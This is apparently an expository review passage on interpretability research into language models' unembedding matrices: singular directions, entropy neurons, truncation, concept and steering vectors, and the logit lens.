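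Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) further tested the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the scale in each LayerNorm with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time. On text similar to the fine-tuning data, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had a loss only 0.03 higher than the same model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place. The entropy neurons became inactive, as expected if they work by changing the scale.

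Without normalization, the final hidden state can grow to any length and the logits to any size. On a broader text collection, the modified GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were similar. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. Removing sequences with tokens that did not occur in the fine-tuning text brought the average back to 2.4.

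Models also adjust their confidence outside the band. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On multiple-choice questions, Phi-2's accuracy stopped rising several layers before the end, while its calibration first worsened and then improved in the last few layers. The researchers averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the hidden state. Pushing the state further along this average direction improved calibration without lowering accuracy. The direction was not concentrated among the smallest singular directions, and it did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2.

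Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence through the logits themselves. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers confidence by favoring rare tokens. An unsure model's predictions usually resemble overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, so favoring rare tokens brings its predictions closer to the overall frequencies.

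Entropy neurons rely on directions where W's singular values are near zero, but most directions in the bottom band have larger singular values. In the ten models that Xu studied, the average squared singular value in the band was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, which is large enough for such directions to change the logits directly.

### Choosing between likely tokens

In the four-token model, the smallest singular direction separates cup from glass. A step of −0.4 along this direction lowers cup's logit by 0.2 and raises glass's by 0.2, which makes glass more likely than cup. The sum of the squared logit changes is 0.08. A step of 0.4 along the largest direction raises the logits of cup and glass by 1.2 and lowers those of table and zebra by the same amount. The sum of squares is 5.76, 72 times as large, but cup's probability changes by only about 0.1 percentage points.

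Xu explains this mismatch by writing both effects as sums over pairs of tokens. Let δₜ be the change in token t's logit after subtracting the average change, so that the δₜ add up to zero. The squared logit distance is D = δ₁² + … + δ_N². Expanding the squared differences over all pairs gives

Σ (δₛ − δₜ)² = N Σ δₜ² − (Σ δₜ)² = N · D,

where the sum on the left counts each pair once. So

D = (1/N) Σ (δₛ − δₜ)².

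The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old probabilities pₜ and the new probabilities p′ₜ,

K = Σ pₜ log(pₜ/p′ₜ) = log(Σ pₜ exp(δₜ)) − Σ pₜδₜ.

For small changes, K is approximately half the variance of the δₜ, with each token weighted by its probability. Xu calls this approximation the Fisher term, F. The same expansion over pairs gives

F = ½ Σ pₛpₜ(δₛ − δₜ)².

The difference δₛ − δₜ is the change in the log-odds of token s against token t. D weights every pair of tokens equally, but gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary has about 20 billion pairs, and almost all of them include a token that would make no sense in the sentence. F weights each pair by the product of the two tokens' probabilities, so only pairs of plausible tokens contribute much. In the four-token model, F is about 0.020 for the step with the small logit change and 0.007 for the step with the large one.

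The singular value also cancels out of the ratio F/D. A step of length ε along singular direction vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢuᵢ, which gives D = ε²σᵢ² and

F/D = ½ Varₚ(uᵢ),

where Varₚ is the probability-weighted variance. The ratio depends only on how much the plausible tokens differ in the direction's token pattern. A direction with a small singular value can therefore have a large effect on the prediction for each unit of logit distance, but the formula does not guarantee it.

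Xu tested whether this happens in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu took the final hidden state at the 128th token and replaced its component in the bottom band with the average component from other texts. Xu compared this with changes in eight random subspaces of the same size, scaled to the same length for each text. The bottom-band changes moved the logits much less, with D at 0.09 to 0.29 times its value for the random changes. But in every model, K and the average increase in loss were several times as large as for the random changes.

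The bottom-band changes replaced the most likely token in 25% to 48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes. The share of texts in which the top token was correct fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for random changes. Xu held the normalization scale fixed, so these figures exclude the mechanism that entropy neurons use. The effects on K and the loss were still larger than those of random changes when Xu let the scale vary.

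In two of the Qwen models, the bottom band of smallest singular directions also contains two or three directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. These directions accounted for about 40% of the squared length of the average bottom-band change. When Xu left them out, K rose from roughly 4 times its random value to about 8 times. Including these directions therefore masks some of the effect of the rest of the band.

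Most of the effect comes from the model's leading candidates, the two tokens with the highest probabilities. If their rows are w₁ and w₂, their log-odds depend on the difference w₁ − w₂. In the four-token model, the difference between the rows for cup and glass is (0, 0, 1), which lies entirely along the smallest singular direction. In real models, Xu measured how much of the squared length of the leading candidates' difference lies in the bottom band. A random direction would have an average of 5% there, but the leading candidates' difference had several times that share.

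Much of this comes from token frequency. When Xu drew pairs of tokens according to their average predicted probability, the pairs' share in the band was 7 to 11 times that of pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The leading candidates' share was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the probability-weighted pairs. So the bottom band mainly distinguishes between tokens that the model often predicts, and to a smaller extent between the candidates in a given context.

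Xu also replaced the band's component with one from another text, in which the model favored the original text's second choice. In the typical text, this moved the log-odds between the top two tokens further toward the other text's log-odds than random replacements did. The extra movement was 15% to 54% of the gap between the two texts' log-odds in nine models, and the result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive. This is better evidence than the geometry alone because it shows that replacing the component can transfer a preference from one text to another.

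The band affects more than the balance between the two leading tokens. Shifts between those two accounted for 27% to 51% of its excess effect on K, while shifts between the pair and all other tokens accounted for 44% to 64%. In eight of the ten models, when a bottom-band change replaced the top token, the new top token was less often the former second choice than under random changes. In a confident prediction, the band may help keep the leading tokens ahead of the rest.

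The texts differed widely, which the averages don't show. The median excess in loss over random changes was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), so the typical text showed almost no excess. The tenth of texts with the largest excess accounted for 63% to 115% of the total. A figure above 100% means the other texts had a negative total. The excess appeared mainly where the difference between the leading candidates had more than 5% of its squared length in the band.

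Directions with large singular values also affect the loss. In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band's component with its average raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as replacing the bottom band's, which raised it by 0.17 to 1.23. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the increases were 0.60 nats for the top band and 0.79 for the bottom. Xu did not scale the two changes to the same length. The top band's total effect is large because it moves the logits much further, but the bottom band has a larger effect per unit of logit distance.

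A possible explanation for this pattern comes from theoretical work on simplified models, which found that during training the weights that exclude implausible tokens keep growing, while those that set the odds between plausible tokens settle at finite values. If the same happens in real models, the distinctions between plausible tokens would end up among the smaller singular directions. Xu's results fit that prediction but do not show that the largest directions exclude implausible tokens.

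### Truncating W by singular value

Developers sometimes compress a matrix by keeping its largest singular directions and discarding the rest. The result has the smallest total squared difference from the original entries of any matrix with the same rank. This criterion counts every token equally, as D does, so the compression discards the bottom band first.

Xu truncated the unembedding matrix W without retraining, replacing the lost component with its average to keep the average logits the same. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing a random 20%. An extra 1.24 nats multiplies perplexity by about 3.5. Removing the smallest directions usually changed the logits less, so a developer who checked only the size of the logit changes would often choose the worse method.

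Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the average Fisher term for removing each one, estimated on a separate set of texts. Removing the lowest-ranked 20% increased the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random truncation did. At most 27% of these directions were also among those removed by singular value.

Another method avoids the problem without the Fisher term. It measures how much real hidden states vary along each direction, then chooses the subspace whose removal changes the logits least on those states. At 20% of the rank, it raised the loss less than the Fisher ranking did in nine of the ten models. About half of what it removed (47% to 63%) still lay in the four smallest bands, so parts of those bands are dispensable, but you can't identify those parts from the singular values alone.

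### Why other tests found little change

*HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) interprets the bottom band differently. The paper presents a method for detecting hallucinations, which are false answers that a model states as fact. The method treats the 95% of directions with the largest singular values as a semantic subspace, which determines the wording, and the remaining 5% as a reasoning subspace, which has almost no influence on the next token. To support this division, the paper reports that the tokens a model originally chose still rank near the top after the bottom 5% is removed.

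The band contains information about whether an answer is correct. Hu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states' components in the band. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on NQ Open, a set of factual questions, it scored 84.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Using randomly chosen singular directions instead lowered the score to 67.6. The band also carries signals about confidence and the choice between likely tokens. Either could help to identify wrong answers, so the classifier's success does not show that the band stores reasoning.

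Xu repeated the removal on web text with Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the HARP study, using the same uncentered matrix. The original top token stayed first in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length, and K was 4.3 times its value for the random removals. Hu and colleagues used questions and answers instead of web text, and their ranking test has no random comparison. A token that drops from first to second also still ranks near the top, even though the model would now output a different token.

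The exact reason for the disagreement is unclear. Xu found that the band's excess effect on the loss was largest when the original prediction had low entropy. This weakens the explanation that HARP's questions produced very confident predictions, which are harder to change.

Two ranking measures can give conflicting results even on the same texts. In Qwen3-8B, the original top token stayed first in about 15% of texts after HARP's removal of the band, slightly more often than after random removals. But its median rank fell to 37,732, compared with 1,110 after the random removals. The removal was unusually large in this model because the band contained 69% of the normalized state's squared length on average. HARP also sets the component to zero, whereas Xu's main experiments replace it with its average, which keeps what is common to all texts.

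Joshi and colleagues removed the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Calibration measures sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They did not compare these truncations with random ones. Accuracy can also stay the same while the probabilities change considerably, or because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones.

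The test also involves only the answer letters. If the rows for A, B, C and D differ mainly along larger singular directions, removing the smallest ones will rarely change which letter scores highest, even if it affects many choices in ordinary text. Without its third direction, the four-token model gives cup and glass equal probabilities, but a multiple-choice test with only cup, table and zebra as options would still give the same answer.

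## Where concepts and steering vectors lie in the spectrum

A developer who wants to change a model's behavior usually starts from a concept direction rather than a singular direction. A concept direction is a direction in the hidden states along which a property such as tense or sentiment varies. It becomes a steering vector when the developer adds a multiple of it to the hidden states during generation. Where such vectors lie in W's spectrum determines how strongly W amplifies them and whether weakening a few singular directions would affect them at all.

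### An inner product made from the rows of W

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to use only the unembedding matrix W. If the rows for "queen" and "king" differ in the same way as the rows for "woman" and "man", the shared difference g is a candidate direction for gender. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal h · (w_queen − w_king), so h · g is positive when the hidden state h makes "queen" more likely than "king".

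Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* why g can still be the wrong vector to add to h. Adding g changes the log-odds of every pair of tokens whose row difference is not perpendicular to g, so making "queen" more likely might also make French or capitalised tokens more likely. A good steering vector s has s · g > 0, and s · g′ = 0 for the direction g′ of every concept that can vary independently of gender.

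Training does not determine which directions are perpendicular. If we multiply every row of W by an invertible matrix A, and every hidden state by the inverse transpose of A, the logits stay the same but the angles between the rows can change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations count as the same.

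Park, Choe and Veitch therefore look for an inner product under which independent concepts are perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. They assume that if we draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, one suitable choice is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

where C is the covariance matrix of W's rows, with every token counted equally. The steering vector that matches g is then s = C⁻¹g. The assumption also leaves d scale factors free. The researchers set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing them.

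Since C equals WᵀW/N for the centered W, multiplying the row difference g by C⁻¹ divides its component along each singular direction vᵢ by σᵢ²/N. The resulting steering vector therefore points much more towards the weakly amplified directions than g does.

In the four-token model, the rows for cup and table differ by (6, −1, 0.5), and 97% of the squared length of this difference lies along the strongest direction. Dividing the components by the squared singular values (36, 2 and 0.5) gives (1/6, −1/2, 1), which has 2% of its squared length along the strongest direction and 78% along the weakest. Adding this vector to the state raises the logit of cup by 1, lowers that of table by 1 and leaves those of glass and zebra unchanged. Adding the original difference would raise the logit of glass almost as much as that of cup.

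The researchers tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb endings, plurals, capital letters and translations. For 26 of them, the difference between a word pair's unembedding rows aligned better with the average difference for the concept's other pairs than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They then took 15 prompts for which "king" was a fitting next word, such as "Long live the", and added the steering vector C⁻¹g for gender to the final hidden state. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while those of "King" over "king" hardly changed. When the added vector was large enough, the five most likely words after "Long live the" were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

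Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product separated concepts almost as well. One of its clear failures was the contrast between common and uncommon words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product separated the concepts but the ordinary dot product did not.

### Almost everything becomes perpendicular

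The four-token example works neatly because, with only four tokens in three dimensions, C⁻¹ can separate any token from any other, whatever they mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the causal inner product and of a follow-up paper on categories of words, argues that something similar happens in real models. After the same transformation, words for joy came out perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories that grouped words like "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" also came out perpendicular. Even an untrained, random unembedding matrix gave the same results.

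Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity typically around 1/√d, or 0.016 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Perpendicular concepts are therefore weak evidence that the causal inner product captures meaning. This also weakens the steering result, because the same near-perpendicularity keeps the odds between "King" and "king" stable. Near-perpendicularity does not explain, however, why a new word pair should align with the average of the others, so that alignment is still evidence for shared directions.

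*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on the construction to place hidden states and token rows in one space.

### Weighting by the current prediction

C counts every token in the vocabulary equally, as the squared logit distance D does. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use a covariance weighted by the model's current probabilities instead:

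Cₚ = Σ pₜ(wₜ − μ)(wₜ − μ)ᵀ, with μ = Σ pₜwₜ.

For a small push δ, the Fisher term from the previous section is F = ½ δᵀCₚδ, so Cₚ measures how much the push changes the prediction. C measures how much it changes the logits.

Suppose a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, uses the dot product b · h to detect a concept in a hidden state h. The usual way to steer is to add b to h, but the change to h that raises b · h by a given amount while affecting the prediction least is proportional to Cₚ⁻¹b. Dual steering, the method the paper proposes, takes many small steps of this kind and recomputes Cₚ after each one.

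Park, Nief and colleagues also object to judging steering by log-odds, as the "king" and "queen" test did. Steering can leave the odds of "King" over "king" unchanged while moving most of the probability from both words to something unrelated. They saw this problem in Gemma-3-4B with a text that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Steering along a probe for third-person verbs was meant to turn "maintain" into "maintains", but on the way much of the probability went to "to". Dual steering moved the probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

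Moving in a straight line between two hidden states causes a similar leak. Halfway between a state that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin", the model favored words such as "the" and "called". Each logit at the midpoint is the average of its values at the two endpoints, so a word's probability there is proportional to √(pq), where p and q are its probabilities at the endpoints. This favors words that are fairly likely at both endpoints over words that are likely at only one.

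The method fails when the model's prediction is too certain. If only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability, Cₚ contains no variation between "father" and "mother", so it has no useful inverse to take the place of C⁻¹. The researchers add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Cₚ, which first pushes the model towards a less certain prediction and then towards the target.

The paper compares dual steering with ordinary steering on verb forms and on English words with French translations, using contexts from web text and a list of more than 300 word pairs. Both methods raised the target concept's probability to nearly 1. Dual steering disturbed the other probabilities less on all three measures, though ordinary steering came close in some cases when the direction was the difference between average hidden states. The proof that dual steering is optimal assumes a probe that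 captures the concept perfectly, which no trained probe does. The paper also tested steering only on the final hidden state, whereas most steering takes place in earlier layers.

### Concept directions in 17 models

In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used the causal inner product to carry concept directions from one language to another. They rescaled the hidden-state space with the covariance of the rows of W, found the best rotation from one language to the other, and compared the result with a rotation alone. As a control, they repeated this with a fake covariance that had the right eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real covariance beat the rotation alone 50.3% of the time, and the fake one beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). The singular directions of W therefore made no measurable difference to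 the transfer.

The decompositions also showed where the concepts lay. Acharya and colleagues extracted concept directions from hidden states in three ways:

- **Difference of means:** the average difference between the final-layer states for the two words of each pair, such as "accept" and "accepts", for 27 concepts in all 17 models.
- **Sparse autoencoder features:** directions from a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, for three models.
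- **Linear probes:** the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two sides of each concept, for two models. (In a third model, the probes did no better than chance for most concepts.)

The Gini deviation measures whether a concept direction leans toward the strong or weak singular directions of the unembedding matrix W. It is based on a curve that runs from the strongest singular direction to the weakest, plotting the cumulative share of the concept direction's squared length against the cumulative share of W's total squared singular values. The deviation is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and it is negative when the concept direction lies more in the weak directions than the singular values would suggest. It averaged −0.282 for the differences of means and was negative in every model. Adding 15 more categories, such as animal sounds and antonyms, hardly changed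 the average.

But a random direction also scores below zero. In the four-token model, the strongest direction accounts for 94% of the total squared singular values, while a random direction has on average only a third of its squared length along it. In the 17 models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Random directions are therefore the right baseline for concept directions, which leaned further towards the weak end in 13 of the 17 models. The average gap was −0.082, less than a third of the raw figure. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

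The other two methods add less support than they seem to, because the scores for the autoencoder features (−0.193 to −0.276) and the probes (−0.167 to −0.185) all fall within the range for random directions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' score of −0.185 is barely below the random score of −0.175. These results make it unlikely that concepts lean strongly towards the top of the spectrum, but the case for a lean towards the bottom rests on the differences of means.

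The average score fell from −0.009 at the input embedding to −0.171 after the first layer and −0.295 halfway through the model. Acharya and colleagues interpret this as a rotation of concepts into the weak directions. But random directions average about −0.2, so the first layer mostly removes an initial lean towards the strong directions, and only in later layers do concepts lean towards the weak directions more than random directions do.

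Differences between rows of W leaned the other way. In four models, the averaged row differences for concepts scored between +0.046 and +0.103, compared with −0.071 to −0.124 for random pairs of tokens. Acharya and colleagues call this contrast a dual geometry. The formula s = C⁻¹g roughly predicts it, since dividing by the squared singular values turns a vector that leans towards the strong directions into one that leans towards the weak ones. The match is loose because the row difference between "queen" and "king" concerns the prediction of those words, while the hidden states come from after the model has read them, when it is predicting what follows.

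### Pushing along strong and weak directions

If concepts lie partly in the weak directions, steering along those directions might do less damage. Acharya and colleagues isolated the parts of each concept direction that lie in the strongest 10% and the weakest 10% of singular directions, then added each part separately at four layers in the second half of each model. They tested five models at six steering strengths and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

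Many of these pushes damaged the model so badly that comparing the strong and weak parts means little. In Mistral-7B, for example, the second-lowest strength raised perplexity by 18,000% for the strong part and 59,000% for the weak part. The researchers therefore counted only settings in which both increases stayed below 1,000%, a rule they chose after seeing the results. Of the 30 settings, 13 met this rule. The difference was statistically significant in seven of them, and in all seven, pushing along the strong part raised perplexity more. The table gives one setting for each model.

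| Model | Strength | Perplexity increase, strong part | Perplexity increase, weak part | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% | < 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0045 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% | 0.12 |

Four of five models is a fair summary, but the p-values are not corrected for the 30 comparisons. The only significant result in the opposite direction, in Qwen2.5-3B at strength 20, fell outside the window because the weak part raised perplexity by 197,000%. The limit of 1,000% is also generous, since a model whose perplexity has risen by 383% no longer writes normally.

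Acharya and colleagues did not establish that a steering vector confined to the weak directions still changes the concept as much as an unconfined one. This is the larger gap in their evidence, because a vector with a weaker effect overall would also do less damage.

The researchers suggest that strong directions carry grammatical information, which would explain why disturbing them hurts fluency. In six of eight models, a classifier recognized parts of speech in English text better from the strongest 10% of directions than from the weakest 10%, but by only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The weakest directions gave better results in both Qwen 2.5 models, and also in the two Qwen models tested on Chinese.

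### Row differences at both ends of the spectrum

*Concepts Whisper* reports that differences between unembedding rows lean towards the strong directions, but Xu found that the difference between the rows for a prediction's top two candidates lies disproportionately in the bottom band.

Xu paired tokens that were both plausible next predictions for a model at one point in a web text. Acharya and colleagues used dictionary pairs, some of which, like "Austria" and "Vienna", rarely compete for the same place in a sentence. The difference matters because much of the effect in the bottom band came from how often the model predicts a token.

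They also used different measures. The bottom band contains 5% of the directions but only about 2% of the total squared singular values. A row difference with 10% of its squared length in the band has twice the share expected of a random direction, which counts as leaning towards the weak end in Xu's comparison. The same difference can have a positive Gini deviation if enough of its remaining squared length lies along the strongest directions.

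The studies also used different matrices. Xu used a centered matrix with the gain folded in, whereas Acharya and colleagues used the raw, uncentered rows for their main results. When they repeated the hidden-state measurements with centered rows, the average moved only from −0.275 to −0.288. Centering could matter more for the row differences, because the average row cancels out of every difference but still inflates the top of the uncentered spectrum. That may be why even random pairs of tokens scored below zero. This effect lowers scores, so it can't explain why concept pairs scored above zero.

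Both findings can therefore be true. Testing the leading candidates and the dictionary pairs on the same prepared matrix, against the same baseline, would show how much of the difference comes from the pairs.

### The tokens inside a steering vector

The direct effect of any steering vector s on the logits is Ws, which shows which tokens the vector promotes. A vector for a writing style might work only by making a few typical words more likely.

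Shengjie Xu's *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) studies a vector that makes models explain things by analogy. The vector is the average hidden state for prompts that ask for an analogy minus the average for prompts that ask for a technical explanation. Adding it in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B raised an overall quality score from 3.22 to 3.94, as rated by another language model on a scale of 1 to 5. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Simply asking for an analogy did better, at 4.54.

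At twice the normal strength, the model began to repeat "imagine" endlessly. The row of W for the token "Imagine" accounts for 10.27% of the steering vector's norm in Gemma and 7.68% in Llama-3.1-8B. A random direction in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a component of about 1.7% along any given row, so the overlap is larger than expected by chance. But it is still small. If these percentages measure the length of the vector's projection onto the row, removing that projection would shorten the Gemma vector by only about half a percent, because the squared lengths of perpendicular components add.

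Shengjie Xu removed the steering vector's components along "Imagine" and related tokens such as "think", "analogy" and "like". At double strength, this cut the number of times Gemma wrote "imagine" from around 40 to between 3 and 6, and Llama's count from 4 to 1. At normal strength, the original and cleaned vectors worked about equally well. The direct push towards "Imagine" therefore caused the looping but wasn't needed for the analogies.

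This does not show that the rest of the vector carries the idea of an analogy independent of words, so Shengjie Xu goes further than the evidence in describing it as predominantly semantic. Subtracting a handful of rows leaves the vector's overlap with all the other tokens, and at three times the normal strength the cleaned vector could still make the model get stuck on "Okay" or "picture". Many answers produced with the cleaned vector also still opened with "Imagine" or "Think of". The vector is added at layer 18 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, so many later layers could produce these words again. Once an answer begins with "Imagine", almost any continuation will be an analogy. Forbidding such openings during generation would show whether the vector needs them to produce analogies.

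### Moving a steering vector to another model

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) found that models with the same tokenizer often arrange their tokens in similar ways. They computed the cosine similarities between 20,000 tokens in each model and correlated the results across models. Correlations were high within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families and low in Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output matrices, only the output matrices were similar across models.

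This let them reuse one model's steering vectors in another. They fitted a linear map A from 100,000 rows of one model's unembedding matrix to the corresponding rows of the other's, then applied A to a steering vector. Vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models could steer the 8-billion-parameter model, even though the models have different numbers of dimensions. The behaviors they tested in Llama 3 included sycophancy, refusal and hallucination.

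Park, Choe and Veitch's argument implies that A is strictly the wrong map for steering vectors, because they belong with the hidden states. If the unembedding rows change by A, the hidden states have to change by its inverse transpose to keep the logits the same. The two maps send a vector in the same direction when A is a rotation with uniform scaling. High correlations between the cosine similarities suggest that A is not too far from such a map, which could explain why using A on steering vectors works.

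### Predictable side effects

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, argue that much of the overlap between concepts is meaningful, whereas Park, Choe and Veitch treat it as something to remove. When people rate words on scales such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, their ratings on different scales are correlated, and three dimensions capture much of the variation. The researchers built 28 such scales from antonym pairs in the embeddings of Gemma 3 models. The positions of 301 words on these scales correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, and three dimensions again captured much of the variance (40% to 55%). Rescaling the space with the inverse square root of the covariance, as the causal inner product does, weakened the correlation with human ratings by about 20%.

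They then moved a word's input embedding along one scale and asked the model about another. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across scales, these side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions. This result is informative because geometry guarantees the proportionality only for the embedding itself, and the effect had to pass through every layer to reach the answer.

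A developer could use this to predict a steering vector's side effects before trying it. It also means that some concepts may be impossible to change without changing others. If a model has learned that beautiful things tend to be kind, a vector that changes only beauty or only kindness pushes the model toward text that was unusual in its training data.

### What the later layers do to a push

W's spectrum describes only the last step, from the final hidden state to the logits, but most steering vectors are added many layers earlier. A small push δ at an earlier layer changes the final hidden state by approximately Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the final state with respect to the earlier one. With the normalization scale held fixed and the gain folded into W, the logits change by approximately WJδ, so the relevant spectrum is that of WJ. In the four-token model,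 for example, the layers in between could turn a push along W's weakest direction, (0, 0, 1), into one along its strongest, (1, 0, 0).

The steering test in *Concepts Whisper* calls for caution because it sorted steering vectors by W's spectrum but added them at layers as far back as the middle of the model. The strong part of a concept direction may no longer be strong after it passes through the remaining layers to W.

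The Jacobian's own singular vectors can serve as steering vectors. Among small pushes of equal size, one along the top right singular vector of J changes the final state most. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes a related method that searches one layer for directions that cause the largest change in a later layer, without needing examples of the target behavior. Such a search can uncover behaviors nobody thought to look for, but someone has to read the resulting text to learn what each vector does. J also differs between prompts and describes only small pushes, while useful steering vectors are often large. A big change in a later hidden state may also have little effect on the prediction, since W may barely amplify it.

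The analogy vectors suggest how much the layers matter. In Gemma-2-2B, post-training left Miyashita's top token lists unchanged, so W is probably much the same before and after. But when Shengjie Xu extracted and added an analogy vector in each version, the best overall score was 3.52 in the instruction-tuned model and 1.38 in the base model. The base model follows instructions poorly, which lowers its score regardless of the vector. However, the vector also shifted the base model's predictions far less. In the Gemma 2 base models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence stayed at or below 0.018 at every layer, compared with 0.086 to 0.100 at the best layer of the tuned models. The two versions' vectors also differ, so the later layers may account for only part of the gap.

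## The logit lens and what it misses

Hidden states have the same number of coordinates at every layer, so a researcher can multiply W by an earlier state as well as the final one. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and described the results in *interpreting GPT*. The method, called the logit lens, shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers.

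To use it, a researcher runs the model on a text and saves the hidden state h after some layer. The state then goes through the steps that normally follow the last layer:

softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here h is the state before normalization, and norm includes the gain. The researcher lists the most likely tokens and repeats the calculation for the other layers.

nostalgebraist's main example was a 48-layer GPT-2 reading the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-2 splits the word "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". After "aut", earlier layers favored "oreceptor", which would have made "autoreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct ending. After "model with 175", the lens showed "million" at first and then a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion". In most cases, the token that the model finally chose already ranked near the top by the middle layers.

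Sometimes the lens showed the right token only in the last few layers. This happened when GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" in a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". At the position of the first "plasma", however, the word ranked unusually high in layer after layer. The model had apparently stored the word there and retrieved it late. A lens reading covers a single position, so a word missing from one position can still be available at another.

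### Why earlier states are readable at all

If h is the state after some layer and F₁, F₂, …, F_m are the vectors that the remaining layers add, the final hidden state is

r = h + F₁ + F₂ + … + F_m.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting all these later additions to zero. Because W is linear, the lens shows the part of the final logits already present at that layer, apart from the normalization scale.

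In the four-token model, the state after an earlier layer might be (1, 0, −0.2). The lens would give glass a logit of 3.1 and cup 2.9, with table and zebra far behind at −3. If the remaining layers add (0, 0, 0.4), the final state is (1, 0, 0.2) and cup has the highest logit. The lens would show table and zebra far behind early on, and cup overtaking glass late.

The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate the hidden state before working on it. The model could still make exactly the same predictions, but W would turn the earlier states into nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training tends to avoid such rotations. A layer that adds to its input leaves the existing coordinates alone unless it learns to change them. Weight decay also favors many small changes over one large one, because it penalizes squared weights, so two changes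 of size ½ incur half the penalty of a single change of size 1. Some models follow this tendency much less than GPT-2 does.

### Where the readings go wrong

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave poor results for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 on an example text.

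One cause is that the coordinates change between layers. The researchers found that the patterns of variation in Pythia-12B's hidden states grew less similar as the layers got further apart. Two rogue dimensions that appear at layer 4 account for some of this drift, but it remained after the researchers removed them.

Another cause is that the later additions don't average out to zero. If the remaining layers add a similar vector in every context, the earlier states all lack it, and the lens's predictions are skewed toward the wrong tokens in the same way each time. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many texts and comparing the result with the average of the model's final predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the divergence between the average final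 predictions of Pythia-160M and those of the larger Pythia-12B was 0.0068 bits.

The singular values of W also distort what the logit lens shows. If two components of the state have equal length, the one along the direction with the larger singular value has more influence on the list of tokens. This weighting is correct for the final state, because the model applies it too. But earlier states also feed into attention and feed-forward layers, whose matrices can amplify quite different directions. For example, the long vector that creates LLaMA-2's attention sink lies almost entirely in the bottom band, so it barely affects the token list even though the model depends on it.

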